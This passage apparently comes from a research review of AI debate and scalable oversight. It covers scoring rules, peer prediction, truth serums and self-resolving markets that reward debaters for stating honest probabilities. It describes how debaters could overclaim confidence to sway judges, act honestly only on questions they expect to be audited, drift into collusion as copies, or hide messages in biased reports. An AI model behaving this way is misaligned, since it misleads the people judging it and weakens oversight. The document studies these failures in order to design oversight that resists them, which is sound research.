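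The latest response is to restrict the arguments that debaters may use. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, let the opponent object that an argument depends too heavily on single claims being right. Suppose Alice says that most published papers on a question support her view, 50 out of 99. One false claim would overturn her majority, so Bob wins by pointing this out. If she instead says that two thirds of the papers support her, and her conclusion is false, then at least a quarter of the papers she counts must not support her. Bob therefore has at least a one in four chance of finding a false claim by checking one of them at random. Ten such checks would catch her about 94% of the time.

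The same method works over several rounds. If Alice splits each claim into 99 and the debate lasts five rounds, there are about 9.5 billion final claims, but Bob has at least a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching a false one in each run, so a few thousand repetitions make him likely to succeed. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do much better if it uses the judge only as a source of answers. True conclusions that rest on fragile arguments still lose, as they do under an earlier protocol in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), which cannot distinguish them from false ones.

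The rule against fragile arguments catches a kind of overclaiming that the judge can see without checking any paper, since 50 out of 99 is a narrow majority. But Bob's random picks help only if the judge can assess the paper he picks. Otherwise, Alice can claim that 90 of the 99 papers support her, and the rule against fragile arguments gives her a reason to exaggerate.

### Should the judge side with the likelier answer?

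A judge who catches a lie still has to decide how much it should count. Alignment researchers discussing debate online in 2020 objected to the natural instruction, which is to side with whichever answer now seems more likely to be true. They argued that early in training, both debaters lie often, so catching one in a lie is weak evidence about whose answer is right, and a judge following this instruction will often let the lie go unpunished. Late in training, if the first debater to answer usually tells the truth, the judge may trust it whatever its opponent reveals.

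The objection continues with a judge who can add only two numbers and wants the total of a long list. The debaters are supposed to split the list in half repeatedly until the judge can check a sum. But a debater who says only "The total is 92" gives its opponent nothing to attack, while an opponent who gives two half-totals risks being attacked on them. A rule that the first debater to state a falsehood loses makes it even safer to withhold the half-totals. Treating every unanswered point as true, as school debate judges often do, rewards whoever speaks last.

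One reply is to have the judge decide only the last narrow dispute, as under the 2020 rules, instead of weighing the two answers as a whole. If neither debater challenges a statement, the judge assumes it would have survived a debate of the remaining length, so a debater who supports its answer should beat one who neither supports its own nor challenges the other's. Barnes and colleagues were dissatisfied with their version of this assumption because debaters object for tactical reasons. A debater with a 10% chance of winning gains from any objection with a better chance than that, whether or not it is sound.

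The reply also recommends that, if no rounds remain and the judge cannot establish a claim, the judge should prefer "I don't know, but I suspect X" to "definitely X". The judge would be choosing the better answer, as Barnes and Christiano later framed the debates. In the storeroom case, this would let 70% beat an unsupported 99%. But a liar can exploit any rule that favours the less certain speaker, including this one, by hedging too.

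If the debaters know which statement is last, a liar can save its claim of 99% for the end, when nobody can object. A participant in the 2020 discussion suggested ending debates at random. *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, a May 2026 post by a former competitive debater, recommends American policy debate's rule against new arguments in closing speeches. Commenters with experience of both kinds of debate were doubtful. One noted that human debaters speak very fast and misuse phrases such as "structural reasons" because judges reward it. Another pointed out that debaters have no reason to concede unless they are rewarded for it, and revived Barnes and Christiano's idea of letting a debater give up a small part of its score for another round.

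### Reducing the judge's own errors

Other proposals assume that the judge will be wrong in predictable ways. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) proposes letting Bob, who argues against Alice's claim, overrule the judge on a small share of questions. Alice then wins only if her argument holds up whichever small set of the judge's answers Bob changes. A saved copy of Bob chooses which answers to overrule, so he cannot adjust his choices as the debate goes on. Testing the copy on a sample of questions checks whether it stays within its share.

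This protects against rare errors in unknown places, but a habit of believing the surer speaker is not rare, since it could affect every question the judge cannot check. In a comment on *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Wei Dai asked how anyone could set the share without correct answers to compare with the judge's. Someone replied, suggesting giving experts more time on some questions, or raising the share until the system stops being useful and then lowering it slightly, but admitted that the second option "isn't amazing". Dai also worried that even a small share might let Bob overrule every answer that matters to one narrow question. In that case, Alice could never win the storeroom debate, even if she was right, because questions about one caretaker are a tiny fraction of all questions.

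Irving has also pointed out that systematic bias can make a verdict unsafe even if the judge examines every branch of an argument, so a better way of choosing branches may not be enough. Judges may also be less able to rely on their own knowledge, because their advantage over models shrinks as models improve. In *Confirmation Bias* (2026), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed earlier successes of simple oversight methods and found that evaluators probably did well partly because they knew things the models did not.

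*Can we trust the judge?* proposes building known human biases into the training of an adversarial debater and modelling the judge with signal detection theory, which measures separately how well a person tells true claims from false ones and how readily they accept claims in general. This could show whether hearing "99%" makes a judge accept more claims, true and false alike, or makes the judge worse at telling them apart. Developers could correct for the first effect by asking the judge to apply a higher standard of proof, but they would have to measure the effect on questions with known answers.

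*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) gives the strictest rule, for a person questioning a single AI system without an opponent. The person accepts an answer only if it passes specific checks, so sounding sure doesn't help the system. The guarantee allows for checks that miss false claims and for mistakes in carrying out the checks. In the storeroom case there is no check to pass, so the person would accept neither answer.

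## Can accurate probabilities be rewarded if the truth is never revealed?

Besides changing how the judge picks a winner, a developer could reward debaters for stating accurate probabilities. A debater that is 70% sure would then expect a lower reward for claiming 99%, even if the claim helped it win. Forecasters are already scored this way, but the scoring depends on someone finding out what happened.

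### Scores that reward honesty

A scoring rule turns a stated probability and an outcome into points. The Brier score, which dates from 1950, is based on the squared gap between the two, with the outcome counted as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Subtracting this gap from 1 makes higher scores better. A debater that says 70% earns 1 − 0.3² = 0.91 if its claim is true and 1 − 0.7² = 0.51 if it is false. The logarithmic score, which the New York University researchers used for their debate judges, is the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome.

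Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, define a scoring rule as proper if speakers can never expect a higher score by stating a probability other than the one they believe. It is strictly proper if they always expect a lower score from stating any other probability.

The proof for the Brier score is short. Suppose a debater really believes that its claim has probability *p* but states *q*. It expects to earn 1 − (1 − *q*)² with probability *p* and 1 − *q*² with probability 1 − *p*. The average simplifies to

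1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*q* − *p*)².

The debater controls only the last term, which is zero when *q* equals *p* and lowers the score otherwise, so the debater does best by reporting honestly. The table shows both scores for a debater that is actually 70% sure, using base-2 logarithms.

| Stated probability | Average Brier score | Average logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | −1.00 |
| 70% | 0.79 | −0.88 |
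| 90% | 0.75 | −1.10 |
| 99% | 0.71 | −2.00 |
| 100% | 0.70 | Minus infinity |

Both scores favour claiming 70%. Claiming 99% instead worsens the debater's expected Brier score by only 0.084 points. The logarithmic score penalises the same exaggeration far more heavily, and a single false claim made with 100% confidence brings an infinite penalty that no finite total can offset. The Brier score favours 70% because it squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* uses the unsquared gap as its penalty, which favours claiming 100%.

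A proper score needs an outcome that the speaker cannot influence. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the Brier score to grade AI agents' forecasts on questions from Polymarket, where people bet on future events. Each question resolves to yes or no on a known date, regardless of what any judge thinks. The storeroom question will never resolve, so the developer needs a substitute for the truth.

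### Why the verdict cannot stand in for the truth

The judge's verdict can substitute for the truth, since every debate produces one. Suppose the developer rewards each debater according to its Brier score, counting a claim as true if the judge accepts it. Suppose also that the judge accepts a claim 60% of the time when it is stated with 70% confidence, and 85% of the time when the same claim is stated with 99% confidence.

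The formula for the average score still applies, with the chance of winning in place of *p*. The debater that says 70% scores 1 − 0.24 − 0.01 = 0.75 on average, and the debater that says 99% scores 1 − 0.13 − 0.02 = 0.85. Overclaiming therefore scores higher, even under a strictly proper rule and before counting any reward for winning.

The proof fails because it treats *p* as fixed. Here the number a debater states changes the chance of winning, so a debater gains by making the verdict more predictable as well as by predicting it accurately. If the judge follows the confidence heuristic, confident claims do both.

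The harsher logarithmic score does not solve the problem. With the same winning rates, claims of 70% and 99% score almost the same, at −1.00 and −1.01. But if the chance of winning rises linearly between those two claims, a claim of 90% wins 77% of the time and scores −0.87, so the debater still does best by exaggerating, though by less.

A developer could hide the debater's stated probability from the judge so that it cannot affect the verdict. The debater would then do best by stating its chance of winning, like the models that bet on their own debates, instead of the chance that its claim is true. It could also keep overclaiming in the arguments the judge sees.

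### Auditing questions that have answers

Another approach is to use the truth where it is available. The developer mixes questions with known answers into the debates, audits some of them at random, and adds a multiple of the debater's Brier score to its reward. The developer hopes that a debater that learns to state honest probabilities on these questions will do the same on the storeroom question.

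Suppose winning is worth 1 point. With the winning rates above, claiming 99% instead of 70% raises the chance of winning by 0.25. It costs 0.084 Brier points in each debate that the developer audits. Overclaiming stops paying when

audit rate × penalty weight × 0.084 > 0.25,

so the audit rate times the weight must exceed about 3. If the developer audits 5% of debates, the weight must be about 60.

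At that threshold, claiming 99% is no better than claiming 70%, but a smaller exaggeration may still be. The Brier penalty grows with the square of the exaggeration, so a small exaggeration adds almost no penalty, while the chance of winning may rise linearly with stated confidence. If it does, each extra percentage point of stated confidence adds about 0.0086 to the chance of winning. The table shows the best confidence to claim under this assumption for a debater that is really 70% sure, with audits on 5% of debates.

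| Weight on the Brier score | Most profitable claim |
|---|---|
| 20 | 99% |
| 60 | 84% |
| 170 | 75% |
| 430 | 72% |

Large weights make training noisier. With a weight of 60, an audited debater that honestly says 70% earns 24 more points if its claim is true than if it is false, while winning a debate earns only 1 point. Most of the reward then comes from a few debates in which luck matters heavily. Auditing more often allows a smaller weight but requires more questions with known answers.

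The calculation assumes that debaters cannot tell questions the developer might audit from questions nobody can check. A debater that can tell them apart will be honest on the questions that might be audited and claim 99% about the storeroom. Partial recognition also weakens the deterrent. If a debater can infer from a question that the chance of an audit is 1% instead of 5%, the weight needed to make claiming 99% unprofitable rises from about 60 to about 300. If the chance is zero, the debater can again state any confidence without penalty.

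The assumption that debaters cannot tell which questions the developer can check is hard to satisfy. Answers to mathematics problems are easy to check, but the problems look nothing like a question about a caretaker. Answers to questions about future events become known later and cannot be in a model's training data, but a debater can easily tell a forecast from a question about a past evening. A better audit set would include storerooms that did have a camera, with the recording kept from the debaters. Such cases would need to be common and varied enough that a debater could not use the lack of evidence in the debate to infer whether the developer had the answer.

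### Paying people to help predict one another

Economists have also designed payments that never use the truth and instead depend on how each report compares with the reports of other people, usually called peers. In the peer prediction method, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed in 2005, the operator treats each person's report as a forecast of what another person will report, and applies a proper score to that forecast.

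For example, suppose two witnesses have each read a different set of records about the caretaker. Before they read them, the door is equally likely to have been locked or open, and each set of records points to the right answer 70% of the time. A witness whose records point to "locked" should give a 58% chance that the other witness will say "locked" (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), while one whose records point to "open" should give that a 42% chance.

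The operator knows these figures, so it converts a report of "locked" into a 58% forecast that the other witness will say "locked", and a report of "open" into a 42% forecast that the other witness will say "locked". If the other witness is honest, a witness with "locked" records gets an average Brier score of 0.756 by telling the truth and 0.731 by lying. Honesty scores higher even though nobody ever learns whether the door was locked.

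The difference is only 0.026 points, so a debater that could raise its chance of winning by 0.25 would lie unless the developer multiplied the peer reward by about ten. The operator must also know in advance how the witnesses' evidence relates to the truth. The most serious problem is that both witnesses can ignore their records and always say "locked", which earns each of them 0.824 points, more than honest reporting would.

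A debater's opponent is a poor peer for comparison because the rules require it to disagree. The developer would instead have to compare each debater with other systems that answered the same question independently and had no stake in the verdict.

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) adapts peer prediction to language models that write full answers. A separate and often much smaller model, called the expert, estimates how likely participant A's answer is before and after seeing participant B's. B earns the increase in the log probability. If the expert's estimate rises from 20% to 40%, B earns log₂ 2, or 1 point. The operator does not need to know in advance how the participants' evidence is related.

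They proved that honesty is an equilibrium when all the models share the same starting beliefs, and approximately an equilibrium when beliefs differ but the pool of models is large and representative. They also ran an experiment in which they first trained Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on 50,000 deceptive answers. Training it again on 120,000 pairs of answers ranked by peer prediction recovered most of the accuracy it had lost. The expert model used for peer prediction had only 135 million parameters, yet this worked better than training on the verdicts of a 7-billion-parameter judge.

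These results suggest that a weak model can provide a useful training signal without checking any claims. But the method has three weaknesses that matter for debate.

- It can fail when liars are numerous. In groups of four with a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones when at least two of the four participants were deceptive. A smaller expert did better, though its results were mixed with three deceivers. In tests with one honest and one deceptive copy of Qwen2.5-7B, the honest copy scored higher on between 44% and 80% of questions, depending on the expert.
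- It works best on subjects with structured reasoning. Across subject areas, the correlation between scores and accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.
- Someone has to choose the expert. Small experts usually worked better than large ones, and scores from a 7-billion-parameter expert were negatively correlated with correctness in one test. Qiu and colleagues recommend choosing the expert on questions with known answers, which again requires a set of questions that resemble the uncheckable ones.

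In most of these experiments, the deceptive models gave false answers because they were told to. Qiu and colleagues also tested MisleadLM, a model that had become deceptive through ordinary training on human feedback, and weak experts could still identify it. They did not test whether the scores would distinguish an honest 70% confidence from an exaggerated 99%.

### Rewarding answers that are surprisingly common

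*A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004) removed the need for the operator to know how people's evidence is related. Each respondent gives an answer and predicts how everyone else will answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than the group predicted, and respondents earn a second score for the accuracy of their predictions.

Suppose 60% of a large group say that the caretaker locked the door, and the geometric mean of the group's predictions is 50% for each answer. People who said "locked" earn log₂(0.6/0.5), or 0.26 points, and people who said "open" lose 0.32 points.

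The scheme rewards honesty because people's own opinions are evidence about what others think. Someone who believes the door was locked will usually expect more people to say so than someone who believes it was open. People therefore expect the rest of the group to underestimate how common their own opinion is, which makes that opinion a good answer to give. This holds even for people who think they are in the minority, so the scheme doesn't push them toward the popular answer. MIT's *Bayesian truth serum* lists medical diagnosis among the subjects Prelec's laboratory has applied this method to, so the method could be relevant to disputes like the one about the X-ray.

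The scheme rewards sincere answers, which can be wrong. If the whole group shares a misconception, the payments will be the same as if the misconception were true. Each respondent also gives only an answer and a prediction about other people, not a probability that the claim is true. A developer could treat the share of copies that answer "locked" as a probability, but the scheme doesn't guarantee that this share is well calibrated.

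Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, used Prelec's score as a training reward to make a model less inclined to change its answers to please a user. This behavior is similar to a debater telling a judge what the judge wants to hear. For each true-or-false question, the model produced 64 responses, each with an answer and a prediction of the percentage of people who would answer "true". These responses served as the group, and nobody supplied correct answers during training.

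The researchers tested SmolLM3-3B, a small open model, on 100 new questions, with and without a statement of the user's opinion. Before training, stating the opinion changed 23% of the answers. After training, it changed 4%, and accuracy when the opinion was stated rose from 80% to 93%. In a version trained on the correct answers, the opinion changed 5%. This is evidence that a reward can discourage a model from pleasing the listener even if the reward doesn't use the correct answers.

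Three of the four other models showed no reliable improvement on the same test. The fourth, Phi-3, improved reliably only when the prompt also asked for a prediction. The researchers used the correct answers to choose which version of Phi-3 to report, and they trained each configuration only once.

The experiments also showed how a group's responses can become uninformative. If all 64 responses give the same answer and predict this with certainty, each earns zero, so the reward provides no signal for training to change them. If every response reverses its real answer, the group earns the same as it would for honesty. When Mytsyk and colleagues removed the reward for accurate predictions, the model ended up giving the same answer to every question.

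The theory did not predict well which methods would work. Two variants of the truth serum with stronger guarantees for small groups did not reliably reduce sycophancy, but a method with weaker guarantees, which gives a larger reward for agreement on a rare answer, did. Even rewarding only the predictions reduced sycophancy, which the researchers' analysis cannot explain. They suspect some of the effect may come from the prompt, which told the model it would get a larger reward for answers that were more common than expected.

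### Forecasting the other forecasters

Reciprocal scoring, a simpler method, rewards forecasters for predicting what other forecasters will say (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, *Reciprocal Scoring*, 2021). It relies on a focal point, an answer people settle on without communicating because each expects the others to choose it. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that if each team expects the others to try to be accurate, its best guess about their forecast is its own best estimate of the truth.

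In their first study, Karger and colleagues randomly assigned forecasters to different payment methods. Forecasters paid by reciprocal scoring were as accurate as those paid according to real outcomes, and both groups were more accurate than a control group. The questions did resolve, which made the comparison possible. This study is the best evidence here that people can produce accurate probabilities without payments based on the truth.

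But the payment would reward any answer equally well if everyone expected it. If a forecaster believes 70% but expects the others to say 85%, the best report is 85%. People in a forecasting study probably expect one another to aim for accuracy, because that is the purpose of such studies. Debaters trained on verdicts don't share that purpose, and they may well expect one another to give the confident number that usually persuades judges. To preserve accuracy as the focal point, the developer would need to keep the forecasters from competing for the verdict.

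### Markets that settle on their own last price

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen combine several of these ideas in a market whose outcome is never revealed. Forecasters arrive one at a time. Each sees the earlier forecasts, adds private evidence and states a new probability. After every forecast, the market has a small fixed chance of closing. When it closes, the operator uses the last forecast in place of the truth and pays each earlier forecaster according to how much closer they moved the market to that forecast, measured with a logarithmic score.

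Suppose the market stands at 50%, you say 70%, and the final forecast is 80%. You earn 0.8 × log₂(0.7/0.5) + 0.2 × log₂(0.3/0.5), or 0.24 points. If you had said 99%, you would have lost 0.34 points.

That calculation assumes your forecast did not affect the final one. If your 99% misled later forecasters so that the market closed at 97%, you would score 0.79. Srinivasan and colleagues identify this as the central difficulty. Forecasters want to match the final forecast, but they also want to push it toward certainty because confident agreement scores higher than hesitant agreement. A debater whose score depends on the verdict has the same incentive.

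Srinivasan and colleagues put enough other forecasters between each person and the final forecast that the effect of one exaggeration fades, provided those forecasters bring independent evidence. The last few forecasters have too few people after them for this to work, so they receive a flat fee instead. For example, if an exaggeration takes ten later forecasters to fade and the operator wants to score about twenty people, the market should close with a chance of 1 in 30 after each forecast, which gives an average of 30 forecasts. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is then an equilibrium. Colluding by repeating the previous forecast is unattractive because nobody improves on it, so everyone earns nothing.

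The proof assumes that forecasters are rational, start from the same beliefs, have evidence that is independent given the truth, and each add at least a minimum amount of information. Questions with many informed observers may come close to meeting these conditions. In the storeroom case, everyone has the same few facts about the caretaker's habits, so later forecasters have no new information that would correct an early forecast of 99%.

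*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a survey of such schemes, is sceptical that a prediction market can work if it is settled at its own final prices, and regards a market without an outside outcome as a bubble with no fundamental value. It describes a market on whether scientific findings would replicate. The replications took much longer than planned, so the researchers settled the market at its final prices, which turned out to predict 75% of the results correctly. But the traders had expected real outcomes to determine their payments, so their accuracy is no evidence that a self-settling market works.

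The replication market suggests that expecting to be checked may be enough to keep people honest, even if no check takes place. A developer could exploit this only while the debaters still believed they would be checked.

*Evidence Markets* (2026) proposes another way to settle a market, in which traders also submit evidence and a language model judges the result from it. For example, traders can submit test questions to help decide which of two AI models is better. The method works when the judge can tell good evidence from bad. If the judge can't check the evidence, the market depends on the same judge that the payment scheme was supposed to replace.

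### Copies that make the same mistakes

Most of these proofs show that no participant gains by lying while the others are honest. That is a weak guarantee when the participants are copies of one AI system, because training changes all of them together. If a training update makes one copy slightly more inclined to say "locked" whatever the evidence, it does the same to the others. In the example of the two witnesses, a slight drift lowers everyone's reward, so training would push against it. But once copies with "open" records say "locked" more than about 14% of the time, each further increase raises the reward. Beyond about 28%, the copies earn more than the 0.756 they would earn by being honest, and their reward can rise to 0.824 without any copy planning to collude.

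The truth serum resists collusion better than simple peer prediction does. Mytsyk and colleagues prove that a large group cannot raise its score for answers by adopting a common rule that ignores or distorts its members' beliefs. But the example of the unanimous group shows that a score of zero gives the group no incentive to return to honesty.

Copies can also share errors when they are sincere. If the two witnesses are copies that have read the same misleading record, each honestly says "open" and earns a high reward because the other agrees. Using models from different companies should help, but those models also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average,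 compared with the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

More recent work shows the same pattern. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) found that models which failed a legal question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right* (2026), a small comparison of GPT-4.1 with three Claude models, found that all four were wrong on 6 of 46 questions, and that GPT-4.1 and Claude gave their shared wrong answers consistently. Agreement between models therefore often reflects a shared misconception, and a scheme that rewards agreement would reward such misconceptions too.

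Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, tested whether polling models improves truthfulness on questions whose answers are not easy to check. Across five benchmarks, taking up to 25 times as many samples did not consistently improve accuracy over a single answer. This is evidence against using raw agreement as a stand-in for truth, but it does not rule out schemes that reward surprising agreement, such as the truth serum.

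Letting the models see one another's opinions, as a self-resolving market does, may make their probabilities less accurate. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) studied groups of open models that exchanged beliefs about factual claims, and some groups confidently agreed on false ones. Changing which models could talk to which made little difference. The models had at most 9 billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently. Before using models in a group, a developer can check for this by pairing them on claims known to be false and measuring how their beliefs change.

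Consensus works well on some problems. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), a group of different models chose the best of 12 candidate answers to each reasoning problem. On one benchmark, the chosen answers were right 56.7% of the time, compared with 30.0% when a single model chose. Errors that the models shared still limited the method's accuracy.

Much of the difference may come from how many wrong answers are possible. Suppose two models are each right 70% of the time and make independent mistakes. On a mathematics problem where wrong answers scatter evenly over 100 possibilities, they will almost never give the same wrong answer, so an answer they share is right 99.8% of the time. The storeroom question has only one wrong answer, so two mistaken models always agree, and an answer they share is right 84% of the time. If the models make all the same mistakes, they agree on every question and are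 still right only 70% of the time, so the second model's agreement adds no evidence that the first is right.

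## What happens in debate protocols where debaters state probabilities?

Several newer debate protocols use people's judgement in place of the truth. Some of them make stating a probability a formal move, with rules for when the probability is wrong and who then loses. The storeroom case is a fair way to test whether each protocol makes 70% the best answer for a debater that is 70% sure.

### A probability for every step

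*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) describes a protocol for tasks that a person could in principle check by answering a long series of small questions. In its example, a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn, and plans to find the studies, discard any with clear methodological flaws and analyse the rest. People may disagree about whether a study has a clear flaw, so the protocol treats the answer as random, as if it came from a randomly chosen person. One debater, Alice, claims that the plan would end in "yes" at least two thirds of the time. The other, Bob, disputes this, and they then go through the plan.

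1. Alice states the probability that a randomly chosen person would answer yes at this step.
2. The debaters draw an answer at random with that probability. Each gets a random number between 0 and 1 from a copy of the other, and they add the two and drop any whole part. If Alice's probability is 75% and the numbers are 0.62 and 0.81, the sum is 1.43, which leaves 0.43, so the answer is yes. The copies cannot communicate, so one honest number is enough to make the draw fair.
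3. Bob either lets the debate go on or stops it because he thinks Alice's probability is wrong.
4. If Bob stops the debate, the judge puts that one question to a large sample of people. Alice loses if the share who say yes is too far from her probability, and wins otherwise.
5. If Bob never stops the debate, the answer at the last step decides it.

People answer at most one step, so longer plans do not require more human answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the honest debater wins at least 60% of the time, however much computing power the liar has. Repeating the debate 101 times and taking the majority verdict raises this minimum to about 98%.

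### How far off is too far

The tolerance depends on how sensitive the plan's result is to small errors. A plan has sensitivity *K* if shifting people's answers by up to one percentage point shifts the result by no more than *K* points. A plan that averages survey answers has a low *K*, while one that checks whether an odd number of people said yes has a very high *K*, because one changed answer flips the result.

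The protocol sets *d* to 150*K*, rounded up. Alice loses a disputed step if her probability is off by 1/(4*d*) or more, and the sample for that step contains

192 × *d*² × log 100

answers. The formula gives no base for the logarithm, but the proof does. For the debaters' own estimates it uses 192*d*² log(100*T*) simulated answers, where *T* is the number of steps, and puts the chance of a large error at 2e^(−*R*/192*d*²) = 1/(50*T*), with *R* standing for the number of simulated answers. That equation holds only for the natural logarithm.

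With *K* = 1, *d* is 150 and the tolerance is 1/600, or about 0.17 percentage points. Settling one disputed step therefore takes 192 × 22,500 × 4.605, or about 19.9 million, answers. (A base-2 logarithm would have given 28.7 million.) Brown-Cohen and colleagues chose constants that suit a proof, and their computer-checked version uses different ones. An ordinary sample-size calculation suggests that about 2 million answers would be enough, which is far more than any developer could collect per debate. The sample grows with the square of *K*, so at *K* = 10 the formula gives about 2 billion.

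A developer could loosen the tolerance, but the guarantee then covers fewer plans.

| *d* | Tolerance | Answers needed for one disputed step | Largest *K* the guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0.17 points | 19.9 million | 1 |
| 25 | 1 point | 553,000 | 1/6 |
| 5 | 5 points | 22,100 | 1/30 |
| 1 | 25 points | 880 | 1/150 |

A single question asked of one random person already has a *K* of about 1, so the lower rows cover only plans whose results barely depend on any answer. They might still be useful in practice. If 70% of people would say yes, even the loosest tolerance flags a debater who states 99%, but not one who states 94%.

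### What the stated number predicts

The people in the sample answer the question without seeing Alice's probability, so she cannot persuade them by stating a higher one. This is an advantage over scoring debaters on the judge's verdict.

But Alice does best by predicting what people will say, which can differ greatly from how sure she is. Suppose the disputed step in the storeroom case is "Did the caretaker lock the door?", and everyone in the sample sensibly concludes from his habits that he probably did, with a 70% chance. Each of them has to answer yes or no, so they all say yes. The share is 100%, and if Alice said 70%, she loses by 30 points. If the sample distrusted caretakers and split evenly, she would lose by 20. She wins with 70% only if about 70% of people say yes, regardless of what the evidence supports.

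If Alice states 100% here, she is not overclaiming as long as everyone understands her number as a forecast of people's answers. But anyone who reads it as the chance that the door was locked will be badly misled. It might be better to ask whether the habits make a locked door at least 65% likely. Alice would still be forecasting people's answers, but they could agree about the strength of the evidence without pretending to know what happened.

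Sampling experts instead of laymen, like using a stronger AI judge, would help with the X-ray question but not with the storeroom question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when people answer some questions wrongly. They also suggest that future work might separate uncertainty due to chance from uncertainty due to the judge's ignorance, which is the distinction that matters for the storeroom question.

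### Biases too small to punish

Any tolerance leaves room for some dishonesty. Holland and colleagues prove that if Alice shifts every probability she states in this protocol by less than 1/(16*d*), her chance of winning stays within about 1.3 percentage points of the plan's chance of ending in yes. With *K* = 1, she can therefore shift each probability by up to 0.04 with almost no risk.

Holland and colleagues worry more about hidden messages than about overclaiming. In their example, the debate is about whether a bridge is unsafe, but the debater also wants to suggest that neglected maintenance caused the damage. It can win honestly on the safety question while biasing its reports to suggest the cause. The information this reveals grows at least in proportion to the number of steps times the square of the bias. At a bias of 0.04 points, that product reaches 1 after about 5.8 million steps,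 so a short debate at the strict tolerance reveals little.

A bias of that size is also far too small to help the storeroom liar. The bias would help more at tolerances that are practical for a developer. With a tolerance of 5 points, the bias is 1.25 points at every step, which could shift the result by about 6 points in a plan with *K* = 5. The proofs no longer apply at those settings, so this is only a rough guide.

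As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let Bob also object to the average error over the last *W* steps. This makes a steady bias detectable at about 1/(*d*√*W*), so a window of 256 steps would catch a bias of 1/(16*d*). In their proof, Alice still wins at least 60% of the time if she is unbiased and her claim is true, but less than 1% of the time if she has a detectable steady bias. The judge has to audit more steps, and the check detects only errors in a consistent direction. A debater that alternated between overstating and understating probabilities would pass it.

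### When the opponent states the probabilities

When Alice makes an obfuscated argument, Bob knows that it has a flaw but cannot say where. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) presented a protocol that gives Bob a task he can do. Alice, the prover, still splits the claim into smaller ones, and Bob, the estimator, states a probability for each. Alice then picks the claim where she thinks Bob's probability is most wrong, and they repeat the process on that claim until they reach one simple enough for the judge to decide.

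According to *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026), Alice gains reward by showing that Bob's probabilities are wrong, and Bob loses less the more accurate they are. Alice can expect a positive reward if she makes correct claims and splits them properly, and a negative reward if she makes false claims and Bob's probabilities are well calibrated. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, the debaters receive rewards in every round, so they don't have to wait for the judge's final decision.

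Suppose a false conclusion rests on 1,024 claims, one of which is false. Bob can give each claim a probability of 1,023/1,024, or about 99.9%, and still call the conclusion false without saying which claim is wrong, because 1,024 claims that each have a 1 in 1,024 chance of error contain one error on average. Alice cannot gain by picking a claim, since she doesn't know which one is false and, as far as anyone can tell, 99.9% is the right probability for each. If she hides the flaw again in the next round, among *q* smaller claims, Bob's probability is off by at most 1/*q*².

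The same arithmetic hurts an honest Alice whose conclusion needs all 1,024 claims to be true, because 99.9% is so close to 100%. The protocol therefore relies on stability, which roughly means that tiny changes in Bob's probabilities must not change the conclusion. According to *Prover-Estimator Debate*, the protocol needs stability to be useful but not to be safe. Without it, Alice still gains nothing by lying, but she may be unable to win when she is honest.

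Debaters who state probabilities can be scored in a way that rewards honest uncertainty. If the penalty follows a proper scoring rule, such as the squared error that Guan and Hou used in their experiment, a debater who is 70% sure of a claim does best by saying 70%. Debaters also don't have to defend a side while expressing doubt, because their task is to state how sure they are.

Alice's choice of claim complicates this. Suppose Bob is well calibrated and gives two independent claims 70% each, while Alice knows the truth and always picks a false claim if there is one. The claim she picks is true only if both are, which happens 49% of the time. Bob then does better by saying about 50%, though 70% is his honest opinion of each claim. The problem disappears if Alice knows no more than Bob. The protocol's proofs assume debaters with similar computing power, but two copies of one model can still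 have different information if only one has read the records.

A human still judges the last claim. If the final question is whether the caretaker had the key and nobody knows, Bob's penalty depends on the judge's guess, so Bob does best by predicting that guess. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists systematic human error as a major problem for debate. It asks whether an estimator could prevent a prover from steering toward questions that people predictably get wrong. These would include questions on which people believe the more confident speaker.

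### Training models on the protocol

Guan and Hou trained language models as the prover and the estimator, in what they describe as the first complete test of the protocol. The models debated whether a given answer to a reading-comprehension question was correct, and the passages often ran to several thousand words. Both models started as copies of Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model, and then trained separately. Guan and Hou updated the estimator after every training round, using the squared error of its probabilities, and the prover every fifth round, using its rewards. Stronger models stood in for the judge and voted several times on each final claim.

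Neither role clearly learned anything. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and its errors varied widely from round to round. The prover's average reward stayed mostly negative, and its behaviour barely changed from the start. Models with 3 and 8 billion parameters did no better, and the larger one took four days for 120 rounds. In a sample debate, the prover's smaller claims had little to do with the claim it was defending, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% at every level, even though it could see the passage.

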